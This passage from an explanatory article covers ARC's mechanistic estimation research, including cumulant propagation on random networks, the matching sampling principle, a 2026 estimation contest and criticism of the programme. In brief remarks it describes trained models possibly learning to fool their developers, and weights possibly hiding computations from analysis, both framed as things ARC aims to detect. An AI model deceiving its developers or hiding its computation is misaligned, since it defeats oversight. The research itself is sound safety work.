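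The approximation in step 4 works much better for pairs of different units than for a unit paired with itself. If two inputs are standard normal and have correlation $\rho$, the covariance after ReLU is

$$\frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \cdots$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, these two terms give 0.1449, and the true value is 0.1453. Different units in a random network 256 units wide typically have a correlation of only about 0.06, so the error is even smaller. But a unit's correlation with itself is always 1, so the two terms give 0.330 instead of 0.341, and widening the network doesn't reduce this error.

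Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculate the statistics that involve the same unit more than once. They also track one extra number when $K$ is odd. With both corrections, the mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$ for a network of width $n$, whereas without them it didn't fall with width.

### Beating sampling on random networks

Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs for a typical error of $\varepsilon$, and each run takes about $n^2$ operations for a network of width $n$, so the total time is proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, random weights, polynomial activation functions (so not ReLU) and a target error of around $1/n$ or less. It guarantees an advantage only when the network is wide enough.

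The algorithms were tested on ReLU networks of realistic widths, with the average over 17 billion samples taken as the true answer. At width 256 with four hidden layers, they reached the same error as sampling with less computation over a wide range of compute budgets, in some cases less than a hundredth as much. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

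These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for hardware.

The most striking results were for rare outputs. Wu and colleagues changed the network's last layer so that each unit's output indicated whether its input exceeded 3, then estimated how often this happened. Their estimates took about as much computation as 5,695 samples, and the relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities down to roughly two in a million. Sampling that many times is less accurate than guessing zero for any probability below one in 5,695.

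The estimates can also guide training, since they change smoothly with the weights. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without showing it any inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

ARC has also reported estimates that compete with sampling for other random objects, such as estimates of the chance that a random logical formula is true. Its talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier white-box methods, which use a network's internals and beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

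### From random networks to trained ones

All the networks in these tests had random weights, except the small one trained to imitate another. Cumulant propagation suits random networks because each unit adds up many weakly related quantities, so its input stays close to a normal distribution and the high-order cumulants are small. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large. ARC doesn't expect the method to work even for a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones that the method tracks.

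ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts with random weights. For the inductive step, ARC wants an algorithm that updates some "advice" after each change to the weights during training. The advice would specify which high-order connections the estimator should track. One suggestion is to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, although ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated.

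The plan is based on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. It holds that, for any kind of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling in the same time, if it is given an explanation roughly no longer than the network. An explanation could simply contain the answer to a question, so the conjecture requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. A stronger version adds that finding the explanation takes no longer than training did.

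Such an explanation might be as large as the model and just as incomprehensible to people. Most of the field aims for explanations that people can read, such as the account of the name movers, whereas ARC's explanations only have to produce accurate estimates.

### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, invited others to improve on these algorithms. ARC acknowledged that its methods break down as depth grows, but strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling. Phase 1 of the contest used networks with 32 layers of width 256.

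One contestant's results go against that expectation, at least for this shape of network. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) describes running the network on 66,048 points, chosen so that averaging over them gives the exact mean of any polynomial up to degree five. It reports that this method had a mean squared error of $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ and used 41% of the permitted computation. It also reports that a cumulant method had an error of $7.2 \times 10^{-6}$, about 28 times as large, and needed three times the permitted computation.

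The figures come from a pseudonymous entrant, so they deserve some caution. The method also combines sampling with calculation. It corrects the means in the first layer with the formula that gives 0.399 above, and the variances in the second layer with exact values calculated from the weights. Using the weights helped in the early layers, but the method still relied on running the network for the remaining ones.

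The shape of the Phase 1 networks also made them difficult for cumulant methods. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of these methods is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. In Phase 1, $L/n$ was 1/8. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase uses width 1,024 and 16 layers, which lowers the ratio to 1/64. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, and the final ranking should show whether cumulant methods regain their advantage on wider, shallower networks.

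### Can the programme reach real models?

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, in a sequence of posts that ARC links to from its blog. He points out that some facts about a language model can't be explained from the model alone. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the full reason lies in world history. Researchers explaining the model have to take such facts as given. But if they may also take it as given that the model behaves well when asked to, their explanation could miss the deception that ARC wants to detect. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts may be taken as given.

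He also worried that a search that rewards deeper explanations could waste effort on theories the model doesn't use. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. The search could then keep working to rediscover Newton's theory and never get to the facts that matter for safety.

ARC's thinking has changed since he wrote, and its later work answers part of this. On the first problem, an ARC researcher's account from mid-2026 treats the data and the model differently. ARC would use samples to learn how often people ask for help with homework, because nobody can deduce that. It would still require a mechanistic account of what the model does with those requests. Unlike nature, the model has been optimised to look good, and its training may have taught it to fool its developers.

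The matching sampling principle doesn't require an explanation of every detail. If a function depends on only ten bits of its input and happens to output 1 for 49% of their combinations, the explanation identifies which bits matter, and the estimator finds the 49% by checking the combinations.

These replies clarify the problem but don't solve it. The same researcher says that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data. More seriously, he writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into advice, and that continuing to fail at this would be "a huge red flag".

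Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights could hide a computation in the same way, then in the worst case no efficient method could uncover it by analysing the finished network. This is partly why ARC wants to watch the network during training, when the structure first appears.

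In *Returning to ARC*, a statement from August 2026, ARC's executive director describes two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
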